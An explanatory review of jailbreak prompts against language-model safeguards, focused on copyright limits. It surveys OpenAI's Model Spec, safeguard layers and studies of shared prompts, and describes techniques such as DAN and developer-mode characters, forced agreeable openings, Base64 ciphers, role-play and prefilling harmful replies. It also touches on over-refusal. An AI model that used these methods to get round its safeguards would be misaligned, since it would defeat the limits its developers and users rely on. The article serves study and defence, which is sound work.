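# Jailbreak prompts against copyright filters and ethical limits in language models

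## What jailbreak prompts are and which limits they target

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a language model produce output its developer has tried to prevent. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt, by repeatedly producing a plausible next word. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it can do this. OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to explain how to multiply a dangerous virus or to type out the lyrics of a song still under copyright. A safeguard is any measure that enforces such a limit, whether the developer has trained it into the model or placed it around the model. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request.

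People write jailbreak prompts for different reasons. In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey that now covers research up to 2026, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) mention attackers who want to expose weaknesses, see how far a model will go, make money or cause harm. Some people write these prompts with the model owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do, which is called red teaming.

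The term "jailbreak" is older than language models and may originally have meant breaking out of a Unix "jail", a closed-off part of the file system that keeps a program away from everything else. iPhone owners made it popular by jailbreaking their phones to install software that Apple had not approved. The term is slightly misleading for prompts because a jailbroken phone stays jailbroken, at least until the next update, while a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and the next person to open a chat meets the same safeguards. Changing the weights is closer to jailbreaking a phone, and is possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that researchers had removed the refusals from Meta and Google models within minutes, on consumer hardware. That is a real weakness of open models, but it is poor evidence about what prompts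 can do.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain requests

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which someone places hostile instructions in material that the model reads while doing another task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives an example. A business uses a model to pick out spam among the comments under a post. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a line telling language models that the comment is relevant and not spam. The business is the model's user but did not write that line, so a model that obeyed it would be following a stranger's instructions.

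The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when a Twitter user compared the technique to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The programmer Simon Willison spread the term and later insisted that jailbreaking was different. In his account, a jailbreak targets the limits on what a model may produce, while prompt injection exploits the model's inability to tell trusted instructions from any other text. Peng and colleagues instead list prompt injection as one of several jailbreaking strategies. The disagreement is partly about labels, since the same words can serve both purposes, but it matters who the attacker is. The person typing a jailbreak prompt wants the forbidden output, whereas the person typing is usually the victim when an injection is hidden in a web page or an email.

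Some attacks are hard to classify as either jailbreaks or prompt injections. For example, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the rule under attack comes from the dealer, not the model maker. OpenAI calls customers like the dealer, who build applications on its models, "developers". Calling them application builders is clearer and keeps "developer" for the company that makes the model. A jailbreak prompt targets that company's own limits, so the dollar-car request is a direct prompt injection.

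OpenAI has moved towards separating manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions given by users or application builders. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, it treated a model misled by a website as one case of a model pursuing the wrong goal. It replaced that version on 29 October 2026, and the new one lists third-party manipulation as a separate risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

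A jailbreak prompt differs from an ordinary request that the model answers. If someone asks for the words of a song and gets them, a limit may have failed, but the user didn't circumvent it. Researchers who report how often a model produced forbidden text with jailbreak prompts therefore also have to report how often it does so when asked directly.

The opposite confusion arises when the model gives a worrying answer that the rules permit. OpenAI wants its models to refuse tips on getting away with shoplifting, but to help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. It accepts that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer, and classes this as human misuse rather than model misbehaviour. A thief who poses as a shopkeeper therefore gets output that the developer never tried to prevent, which is not a jailbreak on the strict definition. A tester who considered only how useful the reply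 was to a thief might well record it as one.

### The path of a request

OpenAI uses the example of a user who asks for the complete text of a children's story, *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*, a title it seems to have made up. Such a request passes through several layers, each of which has different information.

The model receives the user's message after a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and sometimes an application builder's as well. Users do not normally see these instructions, and builders may not know what OpenAI has placed above their own. In the example, the builder has told the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. That contradicts OpenAI's rule on copyright, so the model needs a way to rank instructions. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. It starts with "root" rules, which only the Model Spec can contain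 and nobody can override. Below them come OpenAI's system messages, the application builder's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally a set of defaults that context alone can override. Quoted text, attachments and web pages have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Because the copyright rule is a root rule, the library instruction has no force, and the model should decline and offer a summary.

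A system prompt is text, so it works only as far as the model follows it and cannot block a reply itself. Its author also writes it before the user's request arrives, so it contains no information about that request.

Many services also check the input. A separate program, often a smaller model, scores the user's message and can stop it before the main model replies. From the request alone, it can flag a blunt demand for a named novel fairly easily. It has more difficulty with a demand spread over ten innocent-looking messages, particularly if it scores them one at a time. OpenAI lists "blocking specific requests" and monitoring for unusual activity among the precautions it may take outside the model, but the document doesn't give details.

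The next limit is the model's trained refusal. According to Peng and colleagues, developers usually fine-tune a model on curated examples of good replies and use people's judgements of its output as a further training signal, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A refusal is a continuation of the text that this training has made likely in certain circumstances, not the result of checking a list of banned books. Because a model picks its words partly by chance, the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next.

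The main model receives more information than an input check that scores single messages. It gets the system prompt and the whole conversation, except that ChatGPT drops the oldest parts when a conversation grows too long. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or intent, about what will happen to the output, or about "what safeguards exist outside the model". It cannot verify, for example, that a user who claims to be a librarian is one. Some models also write out hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and OpenAI withholds this from users partly because it may contain material that breaks the rules. A model can work through a forbidden answer in its hidden reasoning and still refuse in the visible reply.

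Last, an output filter can block or cut the reply after the model has generated it. Unlike the earlier layers, it can check the actual words of the reply. This is a large advantage for copyrighted books, because a program can compare the reply with a stored copy instead of guessing at anyone's intentions. OpenAI instructs its models to treat forbidden content as forbidden even when it is written backwards, in cipher or in another language, but a filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss all of these forms unless its makers have prepared for them. Researchers have had to measure how much such filters catch in practice.

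The number of safeguard layers depends on how a person accesses the model. A consumer chat product may have all of them. An application builder who pays for direct access may face fewer, and someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model faces only the trained refusal and any layers they add. A successful jailbreak therefore means different things in different studies. Outside testers often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal. When they get the forbidden text, they cannot always tell which layers were active.

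### The limits in writing

OpenAI's rules for its models fall fairly naturally into six groups for the study of jailbreaks, though this grouping is only a convenience. In 2025, OpenAI itself sorted the material by how absolute each ban was. The model should never produce "prohibited" content in any form, may only rework "restricted" content that the user has supplied, and may produce "sensitive" content in the right setting.

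| Group | What OpenAI's 2025 rules told the model not to produce | What could lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous assistance | Detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, including anything towards biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Nothing, apart from limited reworking of text the user had pasted in |
| Sexual and violent content | Sexual content involving minors; erotica and extreme gore | For minors, nothing at all; for the rest, a scientific, historical, news or artistic setting |
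| Hate and harassment | Attacks on protected groups; praise or help for violent extremism; gratuitous abuse | Critical or educational treatment of hate and extremism; for ordinary abuse, an explicit request |
| Privacy | Private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online | Limited reworking of text the user had supplied |
| Deception | Political messages built to manipulate a particular person or group; help with forging a signature | Persuasion for a general audience fell outside the ban |
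| Copyright | The full lyrics of a protected song, a paywalled article, a whole book | Limited reworking of text the user had supplied |

Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on the kind of limit it targets. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor application builders can change, from defaults, which they can. A balding professor who asks ChatGPT to mock his hairline is changing a default, so the model can reply rudely without breaking its rules. The same reply aimed at someone's religion would break a hard rule. Reports of jailbreaks that consist mainly of getting a chatbot to swear or be insulting may therefore describe only changes to defaults that users were free to make.

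OpenAI's rules also address the more familiar tricks. The model should not let a user's message change how it interprets a higher-level rule. The examples include a command to ignore all previous instructions, a warning that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, a clever argument that the rules permit the request, and an attempt to confuse the model into playing another character. Even a system message announcing a special "safety testing mode" does not override a root rule. There is no exception for a good cause, so a researcher with honest motives should get the same refusal as anyone else.

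Under OpenAI's written rules, most jailbreak prompts should fail, but OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow those rules. It writes the document up to about three months ahead of how the models behave, and it gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. It also cannot cover every situation that real users create. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. That last possibility seems the most important for jailbreaks, because an unusual prompt is almost by definition a situation that training did not cover.

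The October 2026 revision rearranged the whole document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz judges it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command essentially intact and the red lines, OpenAI's most basic commitments, unchanged. Copyright was never one of the red lines, so this does not show whether the copyright rule changed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of law when explaining the purpose of root rules, which would be consistent with keeping copyright among them.

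Other developers do not necessarily write their limits this way. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. When deciding whether a reply crossed a line, testers may have to rely on judgement more often with Claude than with ChatGPT, where they could look up a clause.

### Why copyright is a different kind of limit

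The 2025 Model Spec is long but has little on copyright. It states that the model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while still trying to be helpful, and the rest is examples involving a song, a paywalled news article and a library book. It sets no word limit for quotations. In the song example, the model declines to give the "full" lyrics, which leaves it unclear whether it could give a verse. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, already included respect for creators in its short list of rules, next to the ban on hazardous information.

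Copyright filters and limits on dangerous content address different kinds of harm. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in anyone's hands, while a chapter of a novel is harmless to read and thousands of people may own it. Reproducing the chapter may instead harm the author or publisher, who may lose a sale or a licence fee, and the developer, whom they may sue. OpenAI names protection from legal and reputational harm as one of the three goals of the Model Spec, and the copyright rule serves that goal more plainly than most of the other rules do.

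The copyrighted text may also be easy to find elsewhere. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the spec, objected that the spec's two copyright examples were not alike. Five seconds of searching turned up the complete lyrics to the *Ghostbusters* theme song on a public website, whereas a newspaper had deliberately put the article behind a paywall. This is a fair point about how much harm a refusal prevents, but it is a weaker argument that the model should recite the song, because copying a text may require permission even when anyone can read it for free, and a lyrics site can pay the publisher for that permission.

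Whether copyright protects a text depends on facts outside the text, including the country and the date. A work is in the public domain, and anyone may copy it, if copyright no longer applies to it or never did. British copyright normally lasts for seventy years after the author's death. George Orwell died in January 1950, so *Nineteen Eighty-Four* became free to copy in Britain at the start of 2021. American copyright for a book of that age lasts ninety-five years from publication, so the novel remains protected there until the end of 2044. The same model reply can therefore be unobjectionable in London and a possible infringement in New York, whereas the danger of bomb-making instructions doesn't depend on the country or the age of the text.

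Whether copying is lawful also depends on the use. In the United States, the fair use doctrine allows some copying of protected work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Quoting a stanza in a review is likely to qualify, but reposting a whole book so that others don't have to buy it is very unlikely to. Many other countries have narrower exceptions for listed purposes such as quotation or criticism. A model can't apply any of these tests with much confidence during a chat, because it can't verify the user's stated purpose and often has no information about the country.

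Developers who respond by being strict run into over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the rules allow. For example, refusing to recite an ode by Keats protects no copyright holder. Developers can at least argue that a few needless refusals are acceptable when the aim is to prevent dangerous assistance. That argument is weaker for copyright, because much of what people might want recited is either long out of copyright or short enough to quote.

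OpenAI partly addresses the problem by considering where the text came from. If a user pastes in a song and asks for a translation, the model should assume the user had the right to supply it and should help. This exception does not apply if the user gives only the title or a link. The reasoning is that people who already have a text gain little from having a machine rework it. The rule is practical but does not follow the law closely, since the right to authorise translations generally also belongs to the copyright holder.

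The remaining difference is technical, and it is why copyright is so useful for studying jailbreaks. When a passage appears many times in the training text, training can shape the weights so strongly that, given the opening words, the most probable continuation is the original, word for word, even though the model stores no separate copy of it. Memorisation is this encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, so that someone can recover it. Extraction is deliberately prompting a model to output such text. Regurgitation is the broader term for training text that reappears in the output, whether or not anyone was looking for it. Researchers call a match near-verbatim when the reply follows the original word for word apart from small differences.

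Testers can measure copying by counting the words in a reply that match the original text. The other limits offer no original for comparison, so someone has to judge, for example, whether an answer about explosives is truly dangerous. In large studies, the judge is often another language model. Peng and colleagues point to systematic biases in that method, and to basic limitations of the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a test counts as having got past the safeguards. Counting matching words avoids the need for a judge, but it doesn't establish infringement, since even a long match may be lawful.

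A jailbreak aimed at a copyright limit produces protected text only if the safeguards fail and the model has either memorised the text or can fetch it with a web browser. A model may comply with a request for the lyrics of an obscure song but invent every line. It may also refuse to reproduce a famous song that it has memorised perfectly. When an attempt yields nothing recognisable, the safeguard may have held, or the model may not have had the text.

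## What collected jailbreak prompts ask for and who writes them

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Twitter and Discord. Researchers have since collected many of these prompts, but the collections contain more evidence about how people phrase jailbreaks than about what they wanted, because many shared prompts supply only a story, a character or a set of rules and leave a gap for whatever forbidden question the next person wants to ask.

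### The prompts of 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them as jailbreaks or put them in a place meant for jailbreaks. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

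Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by wording. They measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. This gave 131 clusters, which the paper calls "communities", although they are groups of similar texts rather than people. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and spread across about seven sources each.

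The earliest large family of jailbreak prompts began on Reddit in January 2023 with a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who supposedly did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Later families used a made-up developer mode, a pair of characters who contradict each other, or an imaginary computer inside the chat.

A few families of prompts show what their writers wanted. One demanded profanity in every sentence. Another, which appeared only on the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, set up explicit sexual role-play, and its prompts were so specific that they could fail on other requests. When Shen and colleagues combined one of them with a request for political campaign emails, ChatGPT declined, replying that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns".

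Most people who posted these prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 79% did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days, and the most prolific, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 prompts over about eight months. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites because they feared detection there. A collection built from places researchers can find and join therefore probably misses some of the prompts their writers most wanted to protect.

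### Whether the shared prompts worked

People share jailbreak prompts that do not work, and commenters often argued about whether a posted prompt did anything. Alex Albert started the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the net votes as a signal of a prompt's success over time, but the signal is rough because voters tried different questions on a model that OpenAI kept changing.

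Shen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, for which they had to supply the questions. They took 13 headings from OpenAI's usage policy, including illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, pornography and legal advice, but left out child sexual abuse. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions under each heading. They combined every question with 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 large families, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts on each of six models. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question, and it agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample.

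The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked directly. With a jailbreak prompt it answered 69% on average, and with the best prompt it answered nearly all of them. The effect varied widely by topic. The average rate rose from 5% to 52% for illegal activity and from under 1% to 63% for fraud. The paper names political lobbying as the most vulnerable topic, but the high success rate there mainly reflects that GPT-3.5 rarely refused those questions to begin with. It answered 97% of them without a jailbreak prompt and slightly fewer with one.

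Shen and colleagues also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families, which succeeded 64% of the time on average, almost as often as the well-known ones. Longer prompts did not work reliably better than short ones, although writers kept making them longer.

On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the large prompt families fell to 10%, below the 42% of questions the model answered when asked directly. With some of these prompts attached, the model refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. If so, it recognised them largely by their wording, because light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

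### What has changed since 2023

Shared prompts succeeded far less often in more recent tests. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreak prompts across online platforms, gives success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Part of the gap from the 2023 figures may come from different questions and stricter judging, so the gap is not a precise measure of better safeguards. The lower rates are consistent with the collapse that Shen and colleagues saw in late 2023.

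The places where people share prompts have also changed. In *PrompTrend*, 43% of the jailbreak prompts first appeared on Discord. In December 2025 Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking forum for breaking a rule that, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. According to the same report, new terms of service at X, formerly Twitter, explicitly forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at the threat-intelligence group Open Measures describes jailbreaking as a former niche interest that has become a trade across 4chan, Discord and Telegram, with cybercriminals among the participants. Collections from open forums probably contain an even smaller share of all jailbreak prompts than they did in 2023.

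Forum posts also leave out the many people who try to get past a refusal and never post about it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. That would be roughly 9% of the larger sample they came from. However, the survey counted any attempt to get an answer the chatbot had at first refused. Rephrasing a harmless question after a mistaken refusal would count, although it isn't a jailbreak on the strict definition.

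*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyses logs of 2.2 million conversations from public datasets and reports that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. The researchers conclude that everyday users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication. They scored messages for toxicity and labelled a conversation a jailbreak attempt if the user's side was toxic, and a successful one if the reply was toxic too. This method could count a user who swears about homework as an attacker and miss a polite request for a nerve agent recipe. They chose it because intent is hard to measure in logs, as it is, but the finding is therefore better evidence about rude conversations than about jailbreaks.

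Experienced attackers seem to work differently from hobbyists. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from skilled red-teamers. Some came through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and others from the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. In the red-teaming contest behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), by contrast, 51% of the adversarial conversations relied on impersonation or fiction. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques in that contest, at 9.4%.

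A plausible explanation is that a cipher is awkward to set up by hand in a short contest but useful against a filter that checks plain text. But the 28 jailbreaks were chosen for broad coverage and because a program could apply them automatically, so ciphers may be more common among them than among expert attacks in general.

### Why people write them

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who write jailbreak prompts, in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included researchers at Microsoft and Google, a game designer, students and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers invited people to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. They then tagged passages in the recordings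 and gradually sorted the tags into a theory, rather than starting with a hypothesis.

The main motives were curiosity, fun and concern about what models might do. One participant compared the experience to a trance in which an hour or two disappears. Another asked why it needed a purpose. Albert told Fortune that getting past a refusal felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. The concerned participants wanted the public to see how easily a clever opponent could defeat the safeguards. Some also had professional reasons, such as working in security or hoping to, and others enjoyed the attention. One reached about 100,000 people with a ChatGPT rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

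Inie and colleagues do not list protest against restrictions as a motive. Their early tags include "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but they did not sort these into any category. Protest may have become more important as more people met refusals. It may also have been more common among people their method would not have reached.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious and call it red teaming, although many participants acted without a developer's request. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to crimes. They also recruited people who shared their methods openly, which would tend to exclude anyone planning fraud. The interviews are good evidence that well-meaning jailbreak writers exist and of how they think, but not of what proportion of all writers mean well.

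The interviews produced 35 techniques, which Inie and colleagues sorted into 12 strategies and five broader groups.

| Group | Strategies | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Changes the form of the text, for example by using code or a very formal tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Uses moves that might work on a person, such as distraction or gradually larger requests |
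| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Describes a place where different rules apply, such as an imaginary computer |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; role-playing | Asks for a poem or a game, redirects a story, or assigns a character |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Tries again for a different reply, or asks the model itself for help |

The classification covers attacks ranging from code to poetry, and few of them require programming. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu and colleagues had 92 people of varied expertise write jailbreak prompts. People without technical training also succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

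Inie and colleagues chose not to count how many participants used each strategy, so the table lists possible strategies without ranking them. During the study, participants saw developers block strategies from week to week, and many of the techniques they demonstrated no longer work on the most popular models.

### Disputes about the limits and about sharing

Some writers think that developers restrict the wrong things. One participant in the interviews said that an AI's racist remarks hardly matter because people will be racist or not whatever it says. Another accepted that a company needs an inoffensive model for customer service, but doubted that inoffensiveness mattered much beyond that. A third asked who a rude reply in a private chat could harm when only the person who provoked it would see it. Another worry was that each round of fixes would make models blander, and one participant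 complained of "anodyne waffly answers".

These arguments are about where to set limits, not whether to have them. The harms participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. The participant who was unconcerned by rudeness in private chats objected to bots that insult other people on social media. The argument about private chats is reasonable for swearing, which OpenAI's rules let users request anyway. It fails for working weapon instructions, because they put people other than the reader at risk.

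*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Warwick, makes a more political version of the case. It interprets jailbreak prompts as "counter-conduct", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for resisting the way one is governed. Some of the prompts do use the language of protest. A developer-mode prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection calls ChatGPT's normal replies censored and praises freedom. But its author was trying to manipulate a model and would have had reason to use those words whether or not they were sincere.

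Other people object to publishing jailbreak prompts at all. One of the interviewees had written a popular post that collected examples, and a reader complained that it was turning jailbreaking into a new passion and wished it had never appeared. Creo and colleagues direct a more developed argument at academics. If ordinary users do not invent sophisticated attacks, a researcher may give them one they would not have found alone by publishing it before developers have had time to respond. They call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

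People who share prompts argue that secrecy leaves everyone else unprepared. One interviewee said that application builders have to know about prompt injection because there are products they should not build until it is fixed. Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI and several other organisations, then published their collection because they judged that awareness mattered more than the risk of misuse. Inie and colleagues think that techniques stopped working partly because the community discussed them so openly.

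Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers fix a published weakness faster than strangers exploit it. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. OpenAI had disabled most of the well-known prompts by November, but the oldest of the five most effective ones had by then been online for more than 240 days. Bug bounties avoid part of the problem because a writer can report a prompt privately and still get paid. They are less useful to someone who wants the public to know that a safeguard is weak.

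### Requests for copyrighted text

Little is known about how often jailbreak writers want copyrighted text. Shen and colleagues tested 13 categories of request, and none of them was copyright. The closest was plagiarism, which OpenAI's policy listed under fraud. The omission reflects the policy they worked from, not what people were asking for. A jailbreak prompt with a blank for the question could just as easily be used to request song lyrics.

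The other studies do not show whether copyright requests are rare or whether their methods miss them. Inie and colleagues list the games that participants played with models, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine or instructions for raising the dead, and the harms that worried them. Neither list includes reproducing a protected work. In the logs that Creo and colleagues analysed, a successful request for a chapter of a novel would usually count as a normal conversation, because neither the request nor the chapter is likely to be toxic. Grosse and Ebert asked people whether they had tried to get round a refusal and why, but their account of the questionnaire does not mention asking what the chatbot had refused.

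The ongoing lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft provides some evidence of demand. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the publishers' brief of 4 September 2026 names several custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outsiders set up with their own instructions and can offer to other users. They include Bypass Paywall, Remove Paywall, Article Reader, NYTimesGPT and News Summarizer Ace. According to the brief, Article Reader takes the web address of a paywalled item, then summarises the item and extracts its key points.

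At least a few people evidently thought that others would want help with paywalled journalism. It is less clear whether their tools involve jailbreak prompts. Instructions to summarise a page would not be a jailbreak, but hidden instructions to print whole articles would be an attempted one, because application builders cannot lift OpenAI's copyright rule.

The publishers also had an interest in choosing the most incriminating names, and a tool called Bypass Paywall may not be able to get past a paywall. Experts in the case have searched chat logs for copied articles, but those searches measure what ChatGPT produced, not what people asked for. A tool that starts from a web address also doesn't depend on the model having memorised the article. It can work from the article itself if it can open the page. Otherwise, it may have little more than a headline and a search snippet.

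## Theories of why prompts can undo restrictions

Jailbreak prompts range from ciphers to role-play, and it isn't obvious why such different texts should have the same effect. Most explanations start from the order of a chat model's training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word, then use safety training to teach it to refuse some requests. Safety training makes certain replies less likely, but it isn't designed to erase what the model learned in pretraining.

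### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation called competing objectives. Training pushes a chat model to produce plausible text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the prompt may ask for a reply that opens with cheerful agreement. This request looks harmless, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, the training to produce plausible text favours the forbidden answer over a refusal, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then decline in the next sentence.

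To test this, Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in about 30 different ways and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked directly and 22% when told to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. When told to open with a neutral greeting instead, it answered 6%, so the content of the opening seems to have mattered. Prompts that banned the usual phrases of refusal succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude, and never when the researchers reversed the rules. The samples are small, and 22% is only seven requests. The agreeable opening also never worked on Claude, so the theory is better at explaining why a prompt succeeded than at predicting whether it will.

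Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove the conflict, because it lies in what developers train the models to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, usually penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. Some trade-off between safety and plausible text therefore remains, whatever the model's size.

### Abilities that safety training missed

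The same paper introduced the idea of mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. When the researchers wrote requests in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text.

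That comparison is the paper's best evidence that greater ability can create new weaknesses. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request written in a code it can't decode. They also found that blocking one technique leaves others open. Every role-play prompt failed on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, but some other technique worked for each of the 32 requests.

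The theory has been influential, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their original evidence is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their training data. The theory is also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of its two explanations in hindsight. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to refine the theory by examining which kinds of language each stage of training had covered, but still described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

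A later test used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons about safety before it answers. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report that one familiar technique succeeded 14.3% of the time and a combination of techniques 71.4%. They infer that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together. This is weak support. They used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two rates match success in one and five of the seven categories. The combination also included an appeal to professional expertise, which looks more like competing objectives than an unfamiliar form of text.

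### The first few words of a reply

Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two phrases. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

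The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a model starts its reply by agreeing to a harmful request once in 10,000 times, and then goes on to answer the request in 90% of those cases. It gives harmful answers only 0.009% of the time, even though training has barely reduced the 90%. A prompt that raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 50% therefore raises the share of harmful answers to 45%.

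Qi and colleagues tested the idea in several ways, using 330 harmful requests. In one test, they forced a Llama model without safety training to begin its replies with a few words of refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Google's Gemma model showed a similar drop.

They also compared models before and after safety training by measuring how differently they predicted each token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P and Q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token x. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

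In a final experiment, researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer into the safety-trained Llama's reply and let the model continue. It produced harmful text 42% of the time when given five tokens and 57% when given forty. This method requires control over the model's reply, which open-weight models and some programming interfaces allow but ordinary chat does not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how restrictions fail than of what a jailbreak prompt can achieve.

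Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose an explanation for the shallowness of safety training. Training changes a model most where its predictions were poor. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training predicts the rest of it quite well, so it learns little from the later words. They prove this for an idealised model that is almost certain of every later token. In the two real models they measured, certainty rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of that ideal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the shallowness to early tokens receiving more of the training signal, because they influence all the later predictions.

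If shallowness is the problem, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama further on examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first ten tokens of a harmful reply from 52% to 3%. It was less effective against an attack that uses a computer search to find a string to add to the request. On the same set of requests, that attack's success rate fell only from 37% to 18%.

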